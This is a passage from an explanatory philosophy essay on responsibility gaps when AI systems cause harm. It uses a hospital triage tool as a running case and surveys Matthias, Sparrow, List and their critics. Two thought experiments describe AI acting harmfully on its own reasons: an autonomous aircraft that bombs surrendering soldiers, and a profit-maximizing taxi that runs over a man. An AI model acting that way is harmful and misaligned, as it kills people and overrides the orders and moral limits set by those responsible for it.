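# Who is to blame when AI systems cause harm: responsibility gaps, human control and public acceptance

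## What it takes to be responsible for a harm

Moral philosophy and law both address who, if anyone, deserves blame when a decision that relies on an AI system injures someone. Many people shape such a system, and often none of them could have predicted exactly how it would behave. Some philosophers conclude that this can leave a *responsibility gap*, where harm occurs through an AI system and it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Others think such gaps are rare or do not exist. The question is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings, and a person can be responsible in one sense without being responsible in the others.

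*In the loop, out of sync*, a summary of experiments on how laypeople assign blame, describes a hospital that uses an AI tool for triage, the sorting of incoming patients by urgency. The tool ranks a patient as low priority, so the patient waits and dies of a condition that prompt treatment would have cured. A nurse operates the tool, the hospital's IT staff designed it, and the hospital's board commissioned it. Who is to blame depends on what each of them knew and did, which this description leaves open.

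On the prevailing view, an AI system cannot itself be to blame for a harm. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, rule this out because no legal system treats AI as a legal person and because an AI system cannot choose not to act as it does. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion because they think AI lacks consciousness or understanding.

### The senses of "responsible"

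The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a drunken sea captain to illustrate the different senses of "responsible", a passage Karin Boxer discusses in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because it was his job. He drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it, though he maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A court found him criminally responsible, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart's captain is responsible in all these senses, but in the hospital case a person can be responsible in one sense and not in another.

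*Causal responsibility* is the broadest of them. Porter and colleagues suggest counting as a cause anything that is a "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition qualifies if it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the death, and the rest would not have been enough without it. The tool's ranking passes this test, as do the nurse's decision to follow it, the board's vote to commission the tool and probably the crowded waiting room. A receptionist who typed in the patient's symptoms correctly may also pass, and nobody would blame them. But readers associate the word "cause" so strongly with blame that an NHS England document cited by Porter and colleagues advises investigators of patient safety incidents not to use it at all.

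*Role responsibility* consists of the duties that come with a post. The nurse has to look after the people in the waiting room, the IT staff have to test and maintain the tool, and the board has to decide whether the hospital should use it. Hart thought the word "responsibility" suits duties that need attention over time, so a soldier ordered to pick up one piece of litter has a duty but hardly a responsibility. Some posts carry duties that no one could meet, and Porter and colleagues therefore propose criteria for assigning them: a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. If a hospital tells its nurse to check every ranking against the patient's notes, but also to clear the queue at a pace that leaves no time for checking, the duty to check fails the last two criteria.

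After the death, the family can fairly ask the nurse why the patient stayed in the queue. That makes the nurse *answerable*, which means open to a fair demand to explain and justify one's conduct. The delay would be justified if another patient had stopped breathing, or excused if the screen showed someone else's readings. In either case the nurse would be answerable for the delay but not to blame for it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of answerability that holds regardless of fault. Philosophers use the term in different ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* shows. David Shoemaker ties answerability to a person's evaluative judgments, while others use the term for quite different views.

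*Blameworthiness* requires more than answerability. For Porter and colleagues, a person deserves resentment or a demand for an apology only if the harm was an exercise of their voluntary agency and they also fell short of a moral duty, or of the care and respect that people owe one another. A nurse is answerable whether they spent the hour on a phone or resuscitating somebody, but is blameworthy only in the first case. In the debate over AI, "responsible" with no qualifier usually means blameworthy.

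*Legal liability* means that a person or organization can be punished or ordered to pay compensation. In common-law countries the usual civil claim is negligence. The family would have to show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the death, and that the death was within the scope of the duty. Crimes generally require a prohibited act together with a guilty state of mind. But people can also be liable when they did nothing wrong. An employer is liable for the civil wrongs of an employee (vicarious liability), so the hospital may have to pay for the nurse's carelessness even if the board did nothing wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* gives the example of a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think that the customer owes the owner something, and this can be true even if the customer is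 not to blame.

A person can also deserve blame without being liable. An engineer might know of a dangerous fault in the triage tool and say nothing, and a passing doctor might happen to notice the patient in time. The engineer would deserve blame for putting the patient at risk, but the family would have no injury to sue over.

Porter and colleagues also set out how these senses depend on one another. A person is to blame or liable for a harm only if they caused it and failed to meet some duty or standard. (Vicarious liability fits this scheme a little awkwardly, since the employer pays for another person's wrong.) Neither condition is sufficient. Investigators who have established who held which post, and whose actions led to the death, still have to ask what those people could do and what they knew.

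### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually put two conditions on blame. The *control condition* requires that the person had enough influence over the outcome, and the *epistemic condition* requires that they knew, or should have known, what might happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) presents each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient. Lacey's *Responsibility without consciousness* (2015) traces this pairing back at least to Aristotle, in the idea that people answer for their actions because they can understand the relevant considerations and direct their own behaviour.

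Van de Poel and Sand observe that people commonly assume nobody can be responsible for things beyond their control. It is harder to say how much control is enough. Harry Frankfurt's 1969 thought experiment challenges the natural answer, which is that the person must have been able to do otherwise. Jones is considering some action. Black wants him to perform it and stands ready to interfere with his thinking if he wavers. Jones goes ahead on his own, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza concluded that blame requires only *guidance control*, which means that the action must come from the person's own decision-making and that this decision-making must be responsive to reasons. A nurse who follows the ranking out of indifference, unaware that the override button is broken, is in a similar position to Jones.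 It seems fair to blame the nurse for not trying to override the ranking, but it is less clear that the nurse is also to blame for the death.

The epistemic condition divides into four kinds of awareness. The nurse would need to be aware that accepting the ranking sends this patient to the back of the queue, that doing so matters morally, that it may lead to harm, and that there was an alternative. Each is open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that the person must have had in mind exactly the kind of harm that happened, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. Under most formulations, the harm need only have been reasonably foreseeable, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

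Errors in a model trained on data are harder to foresee than errors in a hand-written program. A programmer can read the program's rules and work out what they will do, but nobody wrote the trained model's rules or can simply read them. Training can also produce many models that do equally well in tests but behave very differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed this for clinical risk prediction and other applications.

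Ignorance is an excuse, but on most views only if the ignorance is itself blameless. If the nurse skipped the session at which the IT staff explained the tool's weak spots, not knowing about them is a poor defence. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that if the nurse didn't realise that skipping the session was wrong, that ignorance needs a culpable origin too, and so on back to something the nurse did in full awareness that it was wrong. Often there is no such act, and then, on their view, blame is not warranted. Most philosophers take this conclusion as a sign that the argument is mistaken. William FitzPatrick replies that people are culpable for their ignorance when it was reasonable to expect them to find out and some vice such as laziness, arrogance or incuriosity stopped them. If no reply of this sort works, it would rarely be fair to blame anybody for a risk they had overlooked.

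### Degrees of fault

The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, defines several degrees of fault. A person acts with *intention* (the Code's term is "purposely") when causing the harm is that person's "conscious object". In one version of the triage case, an engineer sees an enemy's name on the admissions list and alters the tool so that it ranks that patient last. The nurse who trusts the ranking then helps cause the patient's death but is not to blame for it. The Code places knowledge just below intention. To save money, a board might have the tool rank everyone over ninety last. The board may not want anyone dead, but it acts knowingly if it is aware that deaths are practically certain.

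*Recklessness* means knowingly running an unjustified risk. Here the IT staff find in testing that the tool often gives a low rank to patients whose heart attacks come without chest pain, and they tell the board. The board has already announced a launch date, so it goes ahead without telling the ward, and the patient who dies had that kind of heart attack. The board is plainly at fault. Whether the IT staff are too depends on what they could still have done after reporting the problem. Taking even a large risk is not reckless if the risk is justified. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes an example from the Code's drafting: a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient, reasonably believing that the patient has no safer chance, is not reckless. A hospital that switched on a half-tested tool in the middle of a disaster, with nobody free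 to do triage by hand, might defend itself the same way.

*Negligence* is failure to take reasonable care. A competent team would have checked how the tool handled unusual heart attacks, but the IT staff did not, so this time nobody knows that it has the same flaw. Unlike the reckless board, which saw the risk and ignored it, the negligent team failed to notice a risk it should have seen. The Hawaii commentary treats negligence as the least condemnable kind of fault because the negligent person was unaware of the risk, and it acknowledges an argument that criminal law should leave negligence to the civil courts. The Code's drafters replied that the prospect of punishment gives people a further motive to take care before they act. Even so, criminal negligence under the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, whereas a civil claim requires only that the defendant fell below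 the standard of a reasonable person doing the same job. Moral blame for carelessness does not obviously require a gross lapse either.

The control and epistemic conditions require different things for different kinds of fault. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts a model based on intention, which requires a free and voluntary choice and actual knowledge of the facts, with one based on negligence, which requires that the person caused the damage and could reasonably have foreseen it. The IT staff who skipped the check did not actually know about the flaw, so the intention model would clear them, but the negligence model would not.

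In the last version, everyone took reasonable care. The IT staff tested the tool on a wide range of patients and kept monitoring it after launch, the board paid for an outside review and for training, and the nurse examined the patient and found nothing that contradicted the ranking. The patient had a rare condition that looked like a minor one, and the tool got it wrong. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) recommends judging clinicians in such cases much as medicine already does, by whether their reliance on the tool was reasonable given what they knew, and accepts that sometimes none of the parties has done anything wrong. All of them are still among the causes of the death, and the family may still ask each of them for an explanation. The argument for responsibility gaps starts from deaths like this one.

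### Looking back and looking forward

Blame, answerability and liability concern who must answer for a harm that has already happened, while role responsibility mostly concerns who must prevent future harm. A person who neglects a duty to prevent harm will usually have to answer for what follows. For example, a ship's captain is in charge of the ship's safety, so if he neglects it and the ship is wrecked, people will hold him responsible.

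Blame, the duty to fix the problem and the duty to explain what happened can fall on different people. An engineer who joins the hospital a week after the death has a duty to help fix the tool but isn't to blame for the death. A nurse who has since retired no longer has duties on the ward, but the family can still ask that nurse what happened. Time also changes what counts as fault. Everyone may have taken reasonable care before the first death, but once the IT staff have investigated it, they know about the tool's weakness. If they then leave the tool as it is without good reason, a second death from the same cause will result from recklessness.

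People who disagree about duties will also disagree about blame. If one observer thinks the nurse should examine every patient afresh, and another thinks a second look is necessary only when a ranking seems odd, they may well reach opposite verdicts on the nurse after a death, even when they agree on the facts. A hospital can prevent some of these disagreements by putting the duty in writing before the tool is introduced, provided a nurse on a busy shift can carry it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is not appropriate to hold people fully responsible when their responsibilities were unrealistic.

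## The argument that learning machines can leave no one to blame

Accidents often leave nobody to blame, and a patient's death from a rare condition at a careful hospital looks like one. Defenders of the argument for responsibility gaps hold that learning machines will keep causing harms for which nobody is to blame, because the people who build and use them cannot know or control enough to deserve the blame. Andreas Matthias coined the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007.

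### Machines that learn on the job

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, usually in an operating manual, and an operator who uses it within that specification accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, people blame the maker. Responsibility depends on control in both cases, and the manual gives the operator control by letting them predict what the machine will do and decide how to use it.

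Sometimes no one is to blame for an accident. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole, no one is at fault, and society bears the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does for other accidents.

Now suppose the vehicle learns by filming the ground it crosses, recording how difficult each stretch was, and using these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing. Matthias gives similar examples involving other machines. A lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the company loses a lot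 of money. A robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child. He argues that in such cases nobody has enough control over the machine's behaviour to take responsibility for it.

Matthias traces the loss of control through successive kinds of programming. In a conventional program, every error is the programmer's. An expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, may apply them in an order the programmer did not plan, but anyone can still inspect and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numerical weights. Its makers cannot tell from the weights what it has failed to learn, and can find out what it will do only by giving it test cases. With reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts to the results, training can continue during use, so the system may no longer behave as it did when tested.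 In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the software. An autonomous agent may also act where its maker cannot see it, and the maker may hear of a fault too late to intervene. By this stage, he thinks, the programmer has become a "creator of software organisms".

Reinforcement learning matters most to the argument because it makes errors unavoidable. If a week-long conference opens on the 34th floor, the lifts have to adapt to it, and adapt back when it ends. They learn the new pattern by trial and error, so a designer could rule out every error only by stopping them from learning. The designer may be able to prove that the lifts will perform almost as well as possible in the long run, but can't use that proof to predict which passengers will be left waiting on a given day. Matthias considers the reply that designers can at least predict how often errors will occur,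 and answers that a statistic is no guarantee against a particular error, so it does not help to settle who is responsible.

That answer is too quick, because a designer who knows the error rate can foresee that somebody will be stranded, which satisfies most versions of the epistemic condition. The designer may still be blameless, but only if it was reasonable to accept the risk. Matthias partly concedes this when he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning. He also describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images in places with no experienced pathologist. Its makers set it to avoid missing cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. A healthy person who receives a false diagnosis is harmed by a trade-off that the makers chose and understood, whether or not the program learns after its release. If nobody is to blame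 for that harm, it is because the trade-off was justified.

Matthias also does not think human supervision would restore control. Some machines have information their supervisors lack, and others act too fast for anyone to follow. If an expert could check every biopsy, the program would be unnecessary. He also thinks society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. In his view, society must therefore either blame people for what they could not control, which he considers unjust, or find a new way to deal with the gap. Matthias deliberately treats moral and legal responsibility together, but his conclusion is too strong for law, because liability does not always require fault.

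The argument applies more strongly to the hospital's triage tool if the tool keeps learning from each night's patients, because its behavior may change after the IT staff have tested it. If the tool stays fixed after training, the staff can test it for as long as they like before anyone relies on it.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. An agent's actions can depend on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text that the model generates along the way, and what tools and other agents return, so none of the people involved has complete control over the result. This is not enough to show that the developer or user is blameless, because we also blame drivers for some accidents even though nobody has complete control over a car. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives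 the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drove responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the failure. We would blame a driver who had skipped the checks, although she would have had no more control over the wheel when it came off.

### The surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI, rather than a weapon that merely steers itself towards a target. The aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled surrender. The AI understands the situation and its orders, and has made no targeting error. It has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that a massacre would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge.

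Sparrow first considers whether the programmers are to blame. They would be if they had been negligent, but they may instead have warned the military that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case whoever deploys it takes on that risk. His main reason for not blaming them is that an autonomous system, by definition, can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

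The commanding officer is a more natural person to blame. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because the officer accepted that risk in deciding to fire. Sparrow accepts that the same may be true of a weapon that is only unpredictable. But the aircraft chose its own target. The officer's orders influenced that choice but did not determine it, and the more the choice was the machine's own, the less fair it is to punish the officer.

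The last candidate for blame is the machine itself. For Sparrow, to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a fitting object of blame and therefore of punishment. A robot could be locked up, destroyed or, if it earned wages, fined, but he thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. A machine that met these conditions would be a person, so sending it into battle in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk.

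The argument therefore depends on a machine being independent enough to relieve the humans of blame but not developed enough to bear blame itself. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that this middle position is possible. Children make real decisions in battle, and their commanders do not fully control them, yet the children do not understand the moral significance of their actions well enough to deserve punishment. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because most people would hold the commander who armed the children responsible for a great deal.

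Sparrow's treatment of the officer also counts against Matthias's argument, which requires unpredictability to remove blame by itself. If unpredictability alone does not excuse an officer who fires artillery, it is hard to see why it should excuse the company that installs a lift system. Sparrow excuses an officer who deploys an autonomous weapon because the weapon makes a choice of its own. The triage tool is unpredictable in some cases, but it ranks patients because the hospital set it to do so, and it does not choose its own goal. Sparrow's reason therefore applies weakly, if at all, to the board that commissioned the tool.

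### The argument in steps

Despite this difference, both philosophers argue in the same way:

1. The machine cannot be responsible for the harm.
2. In some cases, it would be unjust to hold any human responsible for it.
3. So some harms have no one to blame.

The conclusion follows only if the second premise covers organizations as well as individual people. Christian List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that some organized groups can bear responsibility that does not reduce to their members' responsibility. If he is right, the hospital might be to blame for the patient's death even if nobody who works there is. Many critics reject the second premise outright because they think some designer, manager or user is usually at fault.

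Sparrow also concludes that it is wrong to use autonomous weapons at all. This conclusion relies on a further premise from the ethics of war, that a war is fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He says that killing enemies without anyone answering for the decision treats them like vermin. He also argues that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and that nobody can enforce the laws of war without identifying the people who break them. The premise allows for a few accidents but rules out any type of weapon that typically kills with no one responsible, which Sparrow thinks is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

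One can accept that the gap exists and still reject the ban. Simpson and Müller, as described in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as is feasible, and they would accept some blameless harm from AI on similar terms. Sparrow's premise also may not apply outside war, because he derives it from what an army owes to people it sets out to kill. A hospital is trying to save its patients, and if the triage tool shortens the wait for most of them, each has some reason to want it used.

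### Whether the machine could be to blame

Sparrow excuses the machine because it cannot suffer, which ties blame closely to punishment. But blame is possible without punishment. We blame people who have died, and some philosophers who doubt that anyone deserves punishment still think that people can act cruelly and that others may fairly disapprove. If a machine could deserve disapproval without deserving punishment, its inability to suffer would not be enough to excuse it.

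A better reason for excusing today's machines is that they may not respond to moral considerations. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) distinguish minimal agents, which have something like beliefs and goals and can act on them, from moral agents, which can also recognize moral reasons and act on those. They think autonomous machines are usually minimal agents. The triage tool may not even be a minimal agent. It ranks patients by their symptoms and cannot consider whether it would be wrong to leave a frightened person waiting. A young child who shuffled the patients' files would have a similar excuse.

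In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List uses the example of corporations to argue that AI systems could in principle pass this test. Economists explain what a firm does by attributing goals and beliefs to the firm itself. List thinks that if our best explanations need these attributions, we have provisional grounds for thinking that the firm really is an agent. The same reasoning applies to a robot whose behaviour we can explain only by what it represents and what it is trying to achieve. Agency of this kind is not enough for responsibility. According to *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021), List also requires that the agent can make judgments about what it ought to do and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and has enough control to choose between its options. A corporation might meet the first of these conditions through an ethics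 committee or a compliance department, and List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet it in some other way. He does not require consciousness, although he thinks a conscious system might have a claim to stronger moral protection.

One objection to the comparison with corporations is that an ethics committee consists of people, who can understand a moral reason because they are already moral agents. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks point out that humans contribute directly to an organization's decisions, whereas they contribute to a fully autonomous machine's decisions only indirectly, as its designers, manufacturers and regulators. A company's ability to respond to moral reasons therefore does not show that a machine could do the same. *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez 2019) also concludes that corporate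 responsibility is the wrong model for AI. List's argument still establishes the weaker claim that a responsible agent need not be a single human being.

List argues that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to another party. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and a system's quality can be checked in other ways. For example, a hospital can test a triage tool that is not a moral agent. Current language models can state a moral objection to an instruction and refuse to carry it out, so List's first condition seems closer to being met than it did in 2021. It is still disputed whether a model that does this is responding to the moral reason or reproducing the way people talk about such reasons.

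Other philosophers set a lower standard for blaming machines. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) compare a human taxi driver, Travis, with a self-driving taxi, Tesber. Travis, who cares only about profit, comes upon a man lying in a dark, narrow lane and runs him over, because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. Tesber, which has learned to maximize profit, detects a man in the same position and does the same. It is fitting to call Travis ruthless and to disapprove of what he did. Altehenger and colleagues think this response is just as fitting for Tesber, and that it is a real, if thin, form of blame. Philosophers call it blame in the *attributability* sense, because it attributes a bad quality to the agent on the basis of its conduct.

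Altehenger and colleagues adopt an account on which an agent is blameworthy if its conduct is explained by a desire for something bad or by the lack of a desire for something good. One theory of desire holds that to want something is to have a learning system that treats it as a reward, and many AI systems have such learning systems. Tesber wants profit and has no desire to avoid killing people. If it had had that desire, it would have stopped, and its designers could easily have given it the desire. Altehenger and colleagues use this last point to avoid blaming dogs and toddlers, who could not easily have acquired such a desire. But the fact that the designers could easily have given Tesber the desire is also an excellent reason to blame them.

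Hakli and Mäkelä object that a robot's character comes from its engineers, so the robot is like a person manipulated into doing wrong. Altehenger and colleagues reply that a ruthless person is ruthless whatever made them so. An unhappy childhood may be a reason not to punish someone, but it does not make their act any less ruthless. This reply answers the objection for the thin form of blame, but not for any stronger form. Altehenger and colleagues acknowledge that their account cannot close the responsibility gap when the question is whom to punish or who has to explain what happened.

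Thin blame also wouldn't help much in the triage case. Suppose the developers trained the tool to prioritize the patients in most danger, and it misread a rare condition. By the standards of Altehenger and colleagues, the death shows no lack of good will in the tool, because it had the right aim and made a mistake. Thin blame fits Tesber, which successfully pursued a bad policy, but Matthias's problem is mostly about machines that make mistakes while pursuing a good one.

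Gogoshin looks at what praise and blame do in practice. Blame is unpleasant, so people learn to avoid the conduct that attracts it. Gogoshin argues that because we cannot inspect one another's reasons, these practices test and train only behaviour. A robot that reliably followed its society's moral rules would therefore meet the standard by which we treat each other as responsible. Gogoshin grants that meeting this standard does not give the robot the kind of agency that makes a person deserve blame. That kind requires knowledge and control, and it is the kind at issue in the argument for gaps.

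*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats this as a policy question. If an AI agent causes harm and nobody can find its owner, the state may need a way to hold the agent or an associated entity accountable. Such a scheme might compensate victims or stop the agent from operating. It would not show that the agent deserved resentment, just as a court's power to impound a dangerous car does not show that the car did wrong. For ordinary blame, the first premise therefore seems to hold for the triage tool and most systems in use today, but nobody has shown that it must hold for every machine people might build.

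### What exactly is missing

Even if both premises are true, it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong. Nobody is to blame when a well-maintained wheel comes off, and we do not usually call that a responsibility gap. By Matthias's definition, there is a gap whenever a machine causes harm and no one had enough control to be responsible for it. Other definitions add that somebody ought to be responsible. The overview *Responsibility gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories allow us to attribute and how much someone should bear according to robust intuitions. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say there is a gap only if an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting and no human can be blamed for it. The bombing of the surrendering soldiers seems to meet this definition, but the death from the rare condition does not, because no human or machine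 did anything that calls for blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, each in a different form of responsibility, and argue that machines that do not learn can also cause them.

Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with the *culpability gap*, in which harm occurs and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. The hospital death from the rare condition is an example. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the gap with a partly automated car. Those involved include the driver, the carmaker, a software supplier, the company that built the learning component, other drivers whose data improved it, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. Together they may cause a crash that none of them could individually have predicted or prevented. Large bureaucracies produced the same pattern long before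 AI, and philosophers call it the problem of many hands. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the AI version reduces to this older problem and to questions about collective agency. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse will take less care, that victims will be less likely to receive compensation, and that people who want someone to blame may pick a scapegoat.

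A *moral accountability gap* arises when people cannot explain to one another why they acted as they did. This is close to a failure of answerability, since the demand for an explanation is fair but nobody can meet it. When the patient's family asks why he was at the back of the queue, the nurse can say that the tool put him there but not why, and the IT staff who built it may not know either. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a similar example of a doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to a patient. One cause is opaque models. Another is commercial secrecy, which can keep users from understanding a system that its developers understand well. The gap can exist even when somebody is plainly to blame. If the board recklessly launched a tool with a known flaw, the family can blame the board, but the nurse still cannot tell them why the tool ranked this patient as it did.

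Public bodies have a more formal duty to explain themselves to a parliament, a court or the press. A *public accountability gap* opens when they cannot do so. Suppose the hospital is publicly run. Before it introduced the tool, a nurse decided who should wait, and an inquiry could question the nurse. Now much of that discretion lies with the people who chose the training data and decided how much weight to give each symptom. Few outsiders know who they are or examine their work. If the hospital bought the tool from a company, the company might refuse to disclose how the tool works. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors in the United States who could not or would not explain errors in the systems that allocated welfare benefits.

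The *active responsibility gap* concerns what people do before any harm occurs. It exists when those who design or use a system are not sufficiently aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The hospital's IT staff might believe that their job is to make the tool accurate on average, and that rare conditions are the doctors' concern. The nurse might know that odd rankings need checking but have had no training in spotting them, and work for a manager who complains about delays. Telling the IT staff about their duties would help with their part of the problem, but the nurse needs training and a different manager.

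Only the culpability gap is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. With the other three, somebody may well be to blame, including for letting the gap develop. A board that bought a tool nobody could explain when an explainable one was available might be at fault for the family's unanswered questions, even if it was not at fault for the death. One can accept some of these gaps and reject others. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that AI creates a culpability gap but accepts gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the four gaps are connected and propose addressing them together by designing systems for meaningful human control.

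Different gaps need different remedies, and a remedy for one can look like a remedy for another. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes a way to audit a harmful event involving several AI agents, using records of what each agent did to establish what caused the outcome. Its stated targets are the culpability gap and the public accountability gap. Good records would help an inquiry and would expose an IT team that skipped its tests and kept quiet about it. But if everyone took reasonable care, a complete record would show that they did, and would not narrow the culpability gap.

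Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, considers the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective and would replace it with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. The hospital would have one if somebody had ignored a warning about the tool but the messages recording it had been deleted. A *control misalignment* is a fault in how control is distributed. For example, the tool might determine who waits, although it has no information about a patient who has turned grey since arriving. The nurse who can see him might have no authority to change the order. The hospital could find and correct this fault before anyone died, without settling who would have been to blame.

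In their joint paper, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a related problem they call a *control gap*. It arises when an artificial agent can cause an outcome but lacks the moral control that it should have or at least imitate. A triage tool need not understand why a life matters, but it should behave much as a system that did understand would. If it doesn't, it exposes patients to an unacceptable risk. They regard control gaps as the real danger and deny that responsibility gaps exist, because they think a harm is either a blameless accident or somebody's fault, even if only indirectly.

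A hospital can do more with Veluwenkamp's two concepts than with Matthias's single one. It can keep better records and give the nurse the power to move a patient up the queue. But neither concept covers the case that worried Matthias, in which investigators know everything that happened and still find no one to blame. The more often such cases occur, the more the revision leaves out, and how often they occur depends on whether the second premise is true.

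## The reply that some person is usually at fault

Somebody decided to use the triage tool, knowing roughly what kind of tool it was, and that decision may have been careless even if nobody could have predicted how the tool would rank a particular patient. For similar reasons, most critics of the argument for gaps reject its second premise, that in some cases it would be unjust to hold any human responsible. They disagree about where the fault usually lies and about what to say when nobody is at fault.

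### Carelessness in choosing the machine

According to *In the loop, out of sync*, Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer hold that the standards of negligence and recklessness already cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, develops the idea by comparing AI systems with working animals. A police dog decides for itself, within limits, what to do next, but people do not conclude that its bites are nobody's fault. The breeder has to train the dog for the job, make sure a handler can control it and warn buyers about the risks. The handler has to know those risks and keep the dog away from bystanders. If it mauls a passer-by, we ask who neglected one of these duties. Köhler thinks the same questions apply to people who build and use AI, and that their duties should be stricter because they have more control over a program than anyone has over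 a dog.

The comparison is also a reply to Sparrow, who excused the commanding officer because the aircraft chose its own target. A dog also chooses whom to bite, but Köhler sees no difference that matters for responsibility between using a dog and using a machine that works partly by chance, if each has a five per cent chance of harming an innocent bystander.

According to Köhler, people who say that nobody could foresee a machine's behaviour sometimes mean that nobody can predict what it will do at all. This is harmless in a chess program that plays better than any human, but he calls it reckless to send such an unpredictable armed robot into combat. More often, they mean that the designers made the system reliable but could not completely rule out harm. That is true of every risky tool, and a user who knew about the risk may be to blame if it was too high. If the risk was low and everyone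 took due care, Köhler calls the harm an accident.

This reply depends on knowing what due care requires. People have worked with dogs for thousands of years, but a newly trained model may fail in ways no earlier one did, so it is harder to say how much testing the model needs. Köhler acknowledges that the detailed standards for AI still need working out. An inquiry into the hospital death might therefore have to set the standard while judging whether the board met it. That would be unfair to a board that had done what most hospitals do, but a board that did no testing would fail any plausible standard.

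Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges people who believe in such gaps with the example of an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle on her own and sends it out without trying to identify or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures some bystanders. She could not control it or predict exactly what it would do, but she is clearly to blame. People who believe in gaps could say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless or malicious people, but that is very implausible. If they say instead that it excuses only careful people, they have to identify conduct that would be blameworthy if a conventional machine had caused the harm, but is blameless because the machine was autonomous.

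One plausible answer compares two imaginary hospitals. The first uses a hand-written triage program in which a mistyped number sends patients with a certain symptom to the back of the queue. The second uses a trained model that makes the same error, but nobody can find the cause in its weights. Both hospitals' teams spent a month checking their tools. The first team is at fault because a careful reading of the program would have revealed the mistake. The second team did the same amount of work but had no written rules to read, so it may be blameless. Königs could fairly reply that the second team may have been careless to install something it knew it could not read, but sometimes that choice will have been reasonable.

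Königs also mentions philosophers who doubt that negligence deserves blame, since a negligent person may mean no harm and be unaware of the risk. If they are right, the reply that someone was negligent fails. But he points out that the machine's autonomy would then not be the reason nobody is to blame. A careless driver of an ordinary car would be just as blameless.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

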